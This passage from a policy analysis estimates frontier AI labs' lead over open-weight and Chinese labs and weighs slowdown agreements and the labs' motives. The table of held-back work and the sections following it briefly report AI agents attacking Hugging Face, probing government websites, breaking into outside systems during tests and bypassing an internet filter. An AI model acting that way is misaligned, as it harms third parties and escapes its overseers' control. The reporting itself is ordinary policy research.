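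*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. The attack on one network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (which signed the Seoul Commitments as Zhipu AI) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On the networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It is less confident in the network results because it tested few networks, and it says nothing can be inferred about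 skills other than hacking.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what leading in AI means: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Estimates of how far the model GLM-5.2 trails vary with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis and found it 3.4 months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its hacking ability similar to that of a model four months older, but its overall ability similar to that of one six months older. A negotiator who quotes "the lead" without naming the test could therefore mean any of these figures.

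Newer estimates are at the upper end of that range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking. A September test of how well models understand photos of IKEA furniture assembly found a gap of about seven months. The gap may have widened since the spring, but Epoch and AISI use different hacking tests, so the comparison is weak.

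For Chinese models as a group, Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Amodei wrote in his November essay that US companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Read literally, that is a ceiling, and it is compatible with an average of seven months.

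Some comparisons can't be used to calculate how long outsiders would take to catch up. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. A small difference in score can take a month or a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

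| Estimate | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 for hacking, 6 overall |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
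| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese and American models, his own judgment | rarely more than 6 to 12 |

A cautious drafter could assume that outsiders would catch up in four months, and a less cautious one could assume seven. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese labs, and most of the difference between the two estimates disappears under Epoch's stricter rule, so the difference isn't good evidence that open-weight developers are closer to catching up than Chinese labs.

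### How long a lead lasts

Speeds can be expressed as fractions of the members' normal pace. If members move at speed m and outsiders at speed o, the lead shrinks by o − m months every month, so

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (o − m)

If members have a 4-month lead and slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and is gone in 8 months. If outsiders slow to three-quarters speed, it lasts 16 months. A 7-month lead lasts 14 months in the first case and 28 in the second. If outsiders go no faster than members, the lead does not shrink.

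If outsiders keep working at full speed, members lose four months of their lead whether they stop completely for four months or work at half speed for eight. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If the company got no other useful work done in that time, the delay would use up more than a third of a 4-month lead or about a fifth of a 7-month one. Two of Amodei's proposed 60-day waiting periods would use up a 4-month lead entirely. The actual loss is probably smaller, because researchers can do other work while they wait.

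The formula assumes steady speeds, but the members' normal pace is changing. The Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, describes a review by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers think much of the speedup comes from AI assistance. If the estimate is right, half of Anthropic's current speed is about its full speed in late 2025, and a one-month lead now represents about twice as much capability as it did then.

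The same acceleration could help an outsider. Once its models can do much of its research, its progress may suddenly speed up, and a lead that had been shrinking by half a month each month could disappear much faster. The formula would therefore be least reliable at the stage Amodei wants members to approach slowly.

### What outsiders' speed depends on

Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lags only in computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, including the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from the think tank's work. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, a 16-fold advantage should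 give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.

A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of capability, each accounts for a little over three months. On that assumption, members that permanently gave up half of their computing power would have a one-time loss of about three months of lead, and would keep the rest as long as both sides' computing power grew at the same rate.

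Other estimates of the gap in computing power measure different things. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that argues for keeping chips away from Chinese labs, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and has an interest in the policy, but its figures point the same way as those of the Institute for Progress.

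**Distillation** means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This costs far less than working out good answers from scratch. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale through its paid service. According to ChinaTalk, the February accusations covered 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by the lab MiniMax, which concentrated on programming. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

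Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming skill, because a customer who uses Claude to write software can see each file it edits and each test it runs, and can check whether the code works.

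A lab that is a few months behind can read published accounts of techniques that worked, skip the ones that failed, and buy training data and practice environments after prices have fallen. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy.

**Stolen weights** would give an outsider all the current abilities of a member's newest model at once. The lead would fall to almost nothing, without the gradual narrowing in the formula. The outsider would still need computing power to run the model widely and to build a better one. Anthropic gave protection against theft as one of the main reasons for its six-week delay, so some restraint can help protect a lead even though it uses up part of it.

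Talent should help the Chinese labs catch up, but having less money should slow them down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion, according to a count reported by Caixin Global.

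### Whether followers slow down when leaders do

If outsiders depend on members for new models to copy and new methods to read about, they should slow down when members do. ChinaTalk makes a detailed case for this follower effect. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which Chinese labs should trail because they have less computing power. That would leave them about 6.5 months behind, close to what Epoch measured.

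If members stopped completely, the Chinese labs would soon have copied everything there was to copy. To go further they would have to rely on their own work, which on this estimate is 13 months behind. Members could therefore delay by about 13 months in total before an outsider passed them, twice as long as the measured lead suggests. Let f be the share of the outsiders' natural lag that copying makes up, which the Institute for Progress puts at about half. Then

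total delay before an outsider passes = measured lead ÷ (1 − f)

With members at half speed, each month delays them by half a month, so the time until outsiders pass is twice the total delay.

| Share of the lag that copying makes up (f) | Outsiders' average speed | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | full | 8 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | seven-eighths | 10.7 months | 18.7 months |
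| Half | three-quarters | 16 months | 28 months |
| Three-quarters | five-eighths | 32 months | 56 months |

The three-quarters speed used above for outsiders follows if the Institute for Progress is right that copying makes up half of the lag, and if copied progress loses its value as the members' models age. A Chinese lab doesn't forget what it has learned from Claude, though, so part of the gain is probably permanent. Outsiders would then take between 14 and 28 months to close a 7-month lead.

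The evidence for the follower effect is suggestive. Chinese labs seem closest to the Americans in programming, where they have also copied most heavily. Strong open-weight models have tended to appear after a closed developer had shown what was possible. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek released the first capable open model of that kind four months later. But a later release doesn't prove that the follower depended on the leader. Two teams with similar ideas and more computing power every year will reach the same point at different times even if neither looks at the other's work.

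ChinaTalk disputes the claim that Chinese labs use their chips more cleverly. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason for labs with less computing power to find better methods faster, since finding them takes many experiments. Chinese labs have made important efficiency discoveries, but American labs can use those too.

The estimate that copying closes half of the lag rests on little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. The new defenses against distillation provide a better test. If they work as well as Anthropic says and copying shortens the lag by six months, the Chinese labs should fall further behind over the next year whether or not anyone signs an agreement. If the lag stays at six or seven months, either the defenses aren't stopping enough copying or copying matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks. It would be better to wait for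 that result before relying on the follower effect. If the defenses succeed, the lead will be longer, but outsiders will already have lost much of what they would have lost in a slowdown, so adding the two gains together would count some of the same effect twice.

An outsider might also respond to members' restraint by spending more. A government that thought its labs could take the lead within a year would have a reason to buy more chips and give its best labs priority. Nobody has measured this effect, because American labs have never slowed down for long enough.

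How fast outsiders catch up also depends on whether members delay releases or slow training. If members keep building models but release them six months later, their own progress continues while outsiders wait six months longer to learn from each model. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the members' true lead and perhaps widen it, even though the gap between released models would shrink at first. Slower training would reduce the true lead, but ChinaTalk thinks it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

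Delaying a release doesn't protect a member's lead against rivals that build frontier models themselves. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Amodei's November essay puts American companies only a few months apart, so Anthropic presumably lost most of that lead to other American labs, which did not need Mythos to build something similar.

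### Drawing level and pulling ahead

A lab that catches up will not necessarily overtake the leader. Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, although the Chinese labs have at times been only four months behind. The follower effect would predict this, since a lab that relies on copying runs out of things to copy as it draws level. The order could still change, because a lab can train on a stronger model's code and then improve on it by its own trial and error, using automatic tests to check which programs work.

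thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts in particular that China would go on to push the frontier far by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws a different conclusion from the same limited lead. In his view, making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, and since the American lead is nowhere near that long, an agreement with China is probably necessary. The formula makes this disagreement easier to pin down. To delay by three years in total on a 7-month lead, copying would have to make up about four-fifths of the Chinese labs' natural lag. Few people who defend the follower effect claim that much, so Lifland's conclusion is hard to escape if he is right that safety takes years. If a delay of six months to a year would be enough, members might manage without China.

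Members should decide which of the two events to plan for based on what they fear. A government that fears a hostile state having the world's most capable AI needs to plan for being overtaken. A company that fears losing customers can be hurt by an outsider that only comes close. Danger to the public also arises before anyone is overtaken. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. For that kind of harm, the lead is the time defenders have to prepare, which AISI estimates to be months.

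### Open-weight developers, new entrants and Chinese labs

The measured lead over **open-weight developers** is four to seven months. If members slowed to half speed, these developers would catch up in 8 to 14 months with no follower effect, and in up to 28 months with one. Once a developer publishes a model, every other outsider can use it too, so all of them can advance as fast as the fastest open-weight developer. Outsiders may take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks than these averages suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI, in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

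Nobody can measure a lead over **new entrants** that have not yet released anything. Their speed depends mainly on money, chips and staff. An American startup can rent the same chips as the members, and founders who have just left a member know what worked there. Meta is not a new entrant, but it shows how close a rich developer can come. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, about two months after closed rivals had passed that level. A small company can also go unnoticed, and few people had heard of DeepSeek before it released a model that rivaled the best American ones in January 2025. It would be safer to assume that an unknown entrant could catch up within a few months of getting enough money and chips than to assume that it poses no threat.

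The lead over Chinese labs is about seven months by release dates. A ChinaTalk article adds two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. With a nine-month lead, members could run at half speed for 18 months before Chinese labs caught up, even if those labs never slowed, or for 36 months if copying has halved their lag. Anthropic expects these labs to publish fewer of their best models in future. If they do, the open-weight lag will no longer be a good guide to what Chinese labs can do, and drafters will need to track the open-weight and Chinese lags separately.

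### What outsiders can sell while they are behind

An outsider can take customers without matching the best model, since many customers don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that took Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, which they say nobody used for economically valuable work.

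Outsiders also have an advantage on price. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so real costs may differ. A customer satisfied with last winter's abilities can save most of its bill, and members' restraint makes that choice easier because the newest model they sell is then older too.

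So far, this has not brought the Chinese labs much money. Anthropic says that companies have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier models, and that investors doubt the Chinese models can make money. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, so customers who leave a member may pay a hosting company rather than the model's developer. ByteDance's chatbot, which 80,000 Hours compares with ChatGPT, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that number every week. ChinaTalk concludes that American labs would lose some revenue by slowing down, but not necessarily to Chinese labs.

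Much of the business that members lost would probably go to other American companies with closed models of similar quality, if those companies stayed outside the agreement. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark was 3.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index, and Meta does not have to persuade American companies to trust a Chinese supplier. In terms of the ten-developer game, a member's competitive loss to Meta or Google would probably be several times its loss to DeepSeek.

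## Judging whether fear of outsiders is the real reason

Any developer that refuses to hold back can blame competition, whether or not that is the real reason. Drafters need to know whether it is, because signing up more outsiders will win over a lab that refuses out of fear of them, but not one that would have refused anyway.

In the ten-developer game, outsiders count as the real obstacle if a developer would sign once they stopped taking its customers. With five members and a competitive loss of 0.5, each member would get −1, so a developer refuses, but without that loss it would get 1.5 and sign. With three members, each gets −0.5 even if the outsiders take nothing, so a developer that turns down an agreement of three and blames outsiders is using them as a pretext, however much it resents losing customers to them.

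Nobody can observe what a lab would do without outsiders in the market, so drafters have to rely on indirect evidence. Four questions help them judge the lab's real reason.

1. Has the developer ever held back while outsiders were free to carry on?
2. Has it offered to hold back if others do, on conditions that others could meet?
3. Is the restraint it refuses more than its lead would allow?
4. Would the measures it wants against outsiders also protect its own sales?

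None of these is about whether an executive is sincere, and a sincere executive may still run a company that won't sign. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Karpf (2026), a harsh critic, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition.

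### What Anthropic and OpenAI have held back

Both companies held work back in 2026 while their rivals had promised nothing.

| Developer | What it held back | When and for how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | general release of Mythos | February to June | the model's skill at hacking |
| OpenAI | training of its latest models for release | two weeks in August | its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
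| Anthropic | its riskier training environments | several weeks in the summer | models that broke into outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | from September, with no fixed end | an agent that got around limits on internet access |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | no incident, by its own account |
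| Anthropic | use of a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14 days per model, on trial | concern about recursive self-improvement |

The hold on Mythos lasted longest. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use the model. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* put the number of partners at about 50 and asked whether talk of danger was hiding a shortage of computing power to serve everyone else. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticized Anthropic over a bill it had drafted. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company money, including the hold on Mythos.

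thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, admitted to taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but argued that a bluff would quickly have come out, because the partners included the world's biggest technology and security companies. The working attacks that Epoch got from GLM-5.3 in October support that view, since Anthropic says that model comes close to Mythos at such work without quite matching it. Anthropic may have been short of computing power as well. But a hold on release doesn't stop a developer from using the model itself, so it shows that Anthropic will give up sales for safety and says little about whether it will slow its research.

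OpenAI's pauses did stop training. Axios reported the first in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, was delayed until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the same pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

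OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. Both pauses followed accidents, though, and a company whose agents have just attacked somebody also has to consider how regulators, lawyers and customers will respond. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop quickly, but weaker evidence that it would accept a scheduled wait when nothing has gone wrong.

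Anthropic's delay of pretraining comes closer to what an agreement would require. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work after moving dozens earlier. According to Mynavi News, small-scale research continues during the delay, which Anthropic will extend if the improvements fall short in January. The 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic may still use them for safety and security research during the wait.

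So both companies have held back even though outsiders were not bound to do the same, which is evidence that fear of outsiders doesn't rule out short restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's promise to pause when safeguards fell short. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, recounts that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That same month Anthropic began holding back its first Mythos-class model, though its position relative to competitors had not changed. The company seems to object less to holding back than to being obliged to. It had loosened an obligation before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a 2023 promise about defining future safety levels that a later revision dropped.

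For Google, which endorsed pacing and kept releasing models, there is much less to go on.

### Offers to slow down if others do

Anthropic made its best-known conditional offer in *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's position as saying that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed and somebody could set up a way to enforce it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reads the same document as a call for the world's major labs to slow or pause, and notes that it appeared close to Anthropic's stock market filing. Anthropic had submitted the confidential draft three days earlier, on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026).

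A lab that feared only outsiders would set a condition like this, but so would a lab that wanted to sound responsible without giving anything up. Tech Trenches calls it a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. In the ten-developer game, a developer that loses 0.5 to each outsider should accept an agreement with six members, and only a loss above 5.5 would make it hold out for all ten. So a lab that demands unanimity should be able to explain why it expects a single outsider to do it so much damage. If it can't, fear of outsiders is probably not its real reason for refusing to sign.

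A lab's offer to join an agreement would be testable if it stated who else must join, how much everyone would hold back, who would check and when it would start. For example, a lab could say, "We will wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one, starting on 1 March, if OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do the same and embedded evaluators confirm it." If those four accepted and the lab then found a new objection, that would show that its fear of outsiders had been a pretext. Labs do have an honest reason not to publish such offers, because subscribers claim in their antitrust lawsuit that even public endorsements of pacing are an illegal deal.

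Amodei's November proposal is a better offer than the June one because it specifies a length, a set of companies and an enforcer, and doesn't require waiting for China. Its value as evidence is limited because Congress would have to act first.

For a full pause, though, Amodei's own account partly answers the question. He gives three reasons why stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first is about outsiders. thezvi asks him whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, fear of outsiders is not what keeps Anthropic from agreeing to a full pause, and a treaty that bound every Chinese lab would not persuade it to agree. Anthropic could still be telling the truth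 when it says that outsiders limit how long a waiting period it can accept.

### What the lead would allow

A lab that is seven months ahead of an outsider can't easily blame that outsider for its refusal to hold back for two months. So drafters should compare how long the lab was asked to hold back with its lead over the particular outsider it says it fears.

Anthropic wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but has imposed only 14 on itself. Chinese labs lag by about seven months on average, so one 60-day wait would use up less than a third of Anthropic's lead, even if the company did nothing useful in the meantime. It could wait once or twice and still be ahead. Amodei says American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, so the same wait could use up most or all of Anthropic's lead over them. Fear of OpenAI and Google can therefore explain why Anthropic chose 14 days over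 60, but fear of China can't. An American law could bind both of those rivals, so on this point Anthropic's request for legislation fits its stated reason well.

An open-ended pause by one company would outlast any lead, so a lab that refuses one and cites competitors is at least being consistent.

Anthropic could also afford the lost sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter and about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If Anthropic had sold nothing for six weeks, it would have lost roughly $8 billion. But it has also made itself more dependent on growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however business goes. A developer that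 signs such contracts and then says it can't afford to slow down faces a real constraint, but not one imposed by outsiders.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October described the pretraining delay five weeks before Amodei's essay did. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that pauses could delay revenue and put it behind competitors. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also told investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't take the same precautions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a further warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

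These warnings carry some weight because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. But investors can also sue over an omitted risk, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that risk factors took up about 80 of 261 pages in Anthropic's confidential draft, while SpaceX used around 38 of 277. A warning that restraint could reduce sales is therefore good evidence that the loss is plausible, but it does little to show that Anthropic would hold back if that risk disappeared.

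A more useful figure in the filing is that more than 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If every lab delayed its next model by six months, many customers would have nothing newer to switch to and would keep paying for the old ones. If only Anthropic delayed, they could switch to a rival's new model. The difference between those outcomes is the competitive loss, which the filing suggests is large for a lab that sells little besides AI.

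The draft prospectus also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi concludes from the public version that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but nothing more unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also asked Congress to slow recursive self-improvement down. A developer in the position of the five members who each get −1 would say both things, because it wants a limit on everyone but would be worse off under a limit on itself alone. A developer that only wanted to look responsible could say both as well, so the filing doesn't show whether fear of outsiders is the real reason.

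Investors' reaction to the November delay can't show that delay has no cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to the Associated Press report published by WPXI, but Tech Trenches notes that a stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. The essay also contained good commercial news, including progress in replacing outside software with programs Claude helped write, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell.

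### Rules that might protect a market

Companies often ask for rules that hurt their competitors, and critics of the labs see the safety campaign as an example. In October 2025, David Sacks was already accusing Clark of regulatory capture through a strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti. Karpf argues that all three steps in Amodei's September plan benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require tests that Anthropic already runs. AI Central makes the same argument about the White House Accord. Its six signers already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so if Congress turned the accord into law, only newcomers would have to build them. It adds that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has called the labs' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors.

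This criticism is strongest for fixed costs. Suppose audits, evaluators and paperwork cost $50 million a year. Anthropic, with $35 billion in revenue over the past twelve months, would pay about 0.14 percent of its sales, while a startup with $200 million in sales would pay 25 percent. Amodei replies that Anthropic has backed exemptions for small companies. Lawfare notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie some duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more, which would exempt the startup from those duties. But startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden, and a firm just over the threshold would still pay about 10 percent of its sales.

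The criticism applies much less to the waiting period. A rule that takes effect when a new model is a large advance mostly delays the leading developer while others catch up. Amodei asks for both expensive audits and a waiting period, whereas a company that wanted only to protect its position would ask for the audits and oppose the waiting period.

Anthropic's private proposals are harder to reconcile with its public position. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should not override state safety laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. In October, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously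 injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise that language, and Amodei's November essay called for federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

A bill that hard to enforce would not have kept many competitors out, so the leak is evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants heavy rules to crush small rivals. It better supports the simpler suspicion that Anthropic prefers light rules for itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than nothing. He accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but suspects that other considerations sometimes forced the company to make them.

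Measures against Chinese labs are the hardest to judge because they can protect both safety and sales. Keeping advanced chips from those labs would lengthen the members' lead and weaken the makers of cheap models that compete with Claude. That competition is growing. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August, up from 13 percent in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. In 2026 nearly every major technology company signed a letter defending open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI signed after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign.

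Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and loses customers as a result. thezvi points out that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. OpenAI would gain from weaker Chinese competitors too, so commercial interest doesn't lead every lab to the same policy.

Drafters can distinguish concern about safety from commercial interest by proposing a version of the measure that keeps the safety benefit but removes the commercial one. If a lab says small rivals are dangerous and must be audited, the drafter can propose that the largest members pay for the audits. A lab concerned about safety should accept this, even if reluctantly.

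### Distrust and restraint that nobody can check

OpenAI complains that it can't tell what standards other labs follow, and gives its September pause as an example. This is closer to a fear of cheating than a fear of outsiders, since those labs could join the agreement as easily as stay out of it. Inspection should ease a fear of cheating, so drafters can use it to tell the two fears apart. If evaluators confirmed that Anthropic and Google were holding to the same standard and OpenAI still refused to sign because of DeepSeek, outsiders would be the obstacle. If it refused for a new reason, neither explanation would hold. OpenAI has helped others check its own progress by publishing its models' perplexity over time, information it calls competitively sensitive.

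Nobody outside Anthropic can yet check its restraint in the same way. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Amodei doesn't say in his essay whether anyone will verify the 14 days or log which jobs touched the new model. The same critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk. A rival weighing its own six-week delay needs stronger evidence than that, and a lab that isn't about to sell shares would risk little by falsely claiming restraint.

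Embedded evaluators are the proposed remedy, and they have had a mixed start. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron. He argues that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires banks to admit them. His objections are a good reason to give evaluators legal backing, as Amodei now proposes, and to let them see a lab's schedule before it announces a delay.

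### Companies that screen DNA orders at their own cost

Five companies that make DNA to order founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 because some of the genetic sequences that customers order belong to dangerous viruses or toxins. Members pay to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. There have always been DNA makers outside the consortium, and most countries don't require them to do either.

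The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, and it has repeated that figure even as its membership and the market changed. The membership has grown well beyond the five founders and includes Chinese companies such as BGI. On the first of the four questions, these companies have held back for 17 years while outsiders were not bound.

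Members could afford to screen because screening costs little and barely delays an order. That cost matters more now that DNA is cheaper. If a check costs $2, it adds 0.2 percent to a $1,000 order but 4 percent to a $50 one, and a supplier that skips it can undercut suppliers that screen. Members also had commercial reasons to screen, since a company that shipped a pathogen to a terrorist would probably not survive the publicity.

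The restraint has stayed modest, however. In 2024 a team led by Kevin Esvelt at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped its disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. That year the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen orders. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

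Screening is more like hosting embedded evaluators than like observing a waiting period. Evaluators require some money and some loss of secrecy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted them without waiting for anyone else. A lab that says outsiders prevent it from accepting evaluators should have to explain why gene-synthesis companies could do something similar. A 60-day wait would be a much greater burden, and the consortium's history gives no reason to think that companies would accept one while a fifth of the market stayed outside. That fifth matters even for screening, because a buyer can avoid the check by finding one supplier that doesn't make it.

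## Deciding whether to require a minimum number of members

The DNA suppliers could begin screening without waiting for others because it cost them little. Signing first is much riskier for a developer that has to delay its models. In the ten-developer game, with a competitive loss of 0.5 to each outsider, a developer that signs alone and holds back at once gets 1 − 3.5 − 4.5 = −7. With two signatories, each gets −5.5, and signatories don't come out ahead until a sixth developer signs.

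A minimum-participation clause delays an agreement until enough developers have signed it, so early signers do not risk being bound on their own. In an AI agreement it might read, "This agreement takes effect thirty days after the eighth developer signs it. Until then it binds nobody."

1. The developers settle the whole text, including the number.
2. Each developer that wants to join signs. It promises to hold back if enough others sign, and until then it may train and release as it likes.
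3. A neutral office counts the signatures and announces the eighth.
4. Thirty days later the limits bind all eight signers on the same day. Anyone who signs after that comes under the limits on joining.

Almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of members, according to *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011).

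### What the clause changes

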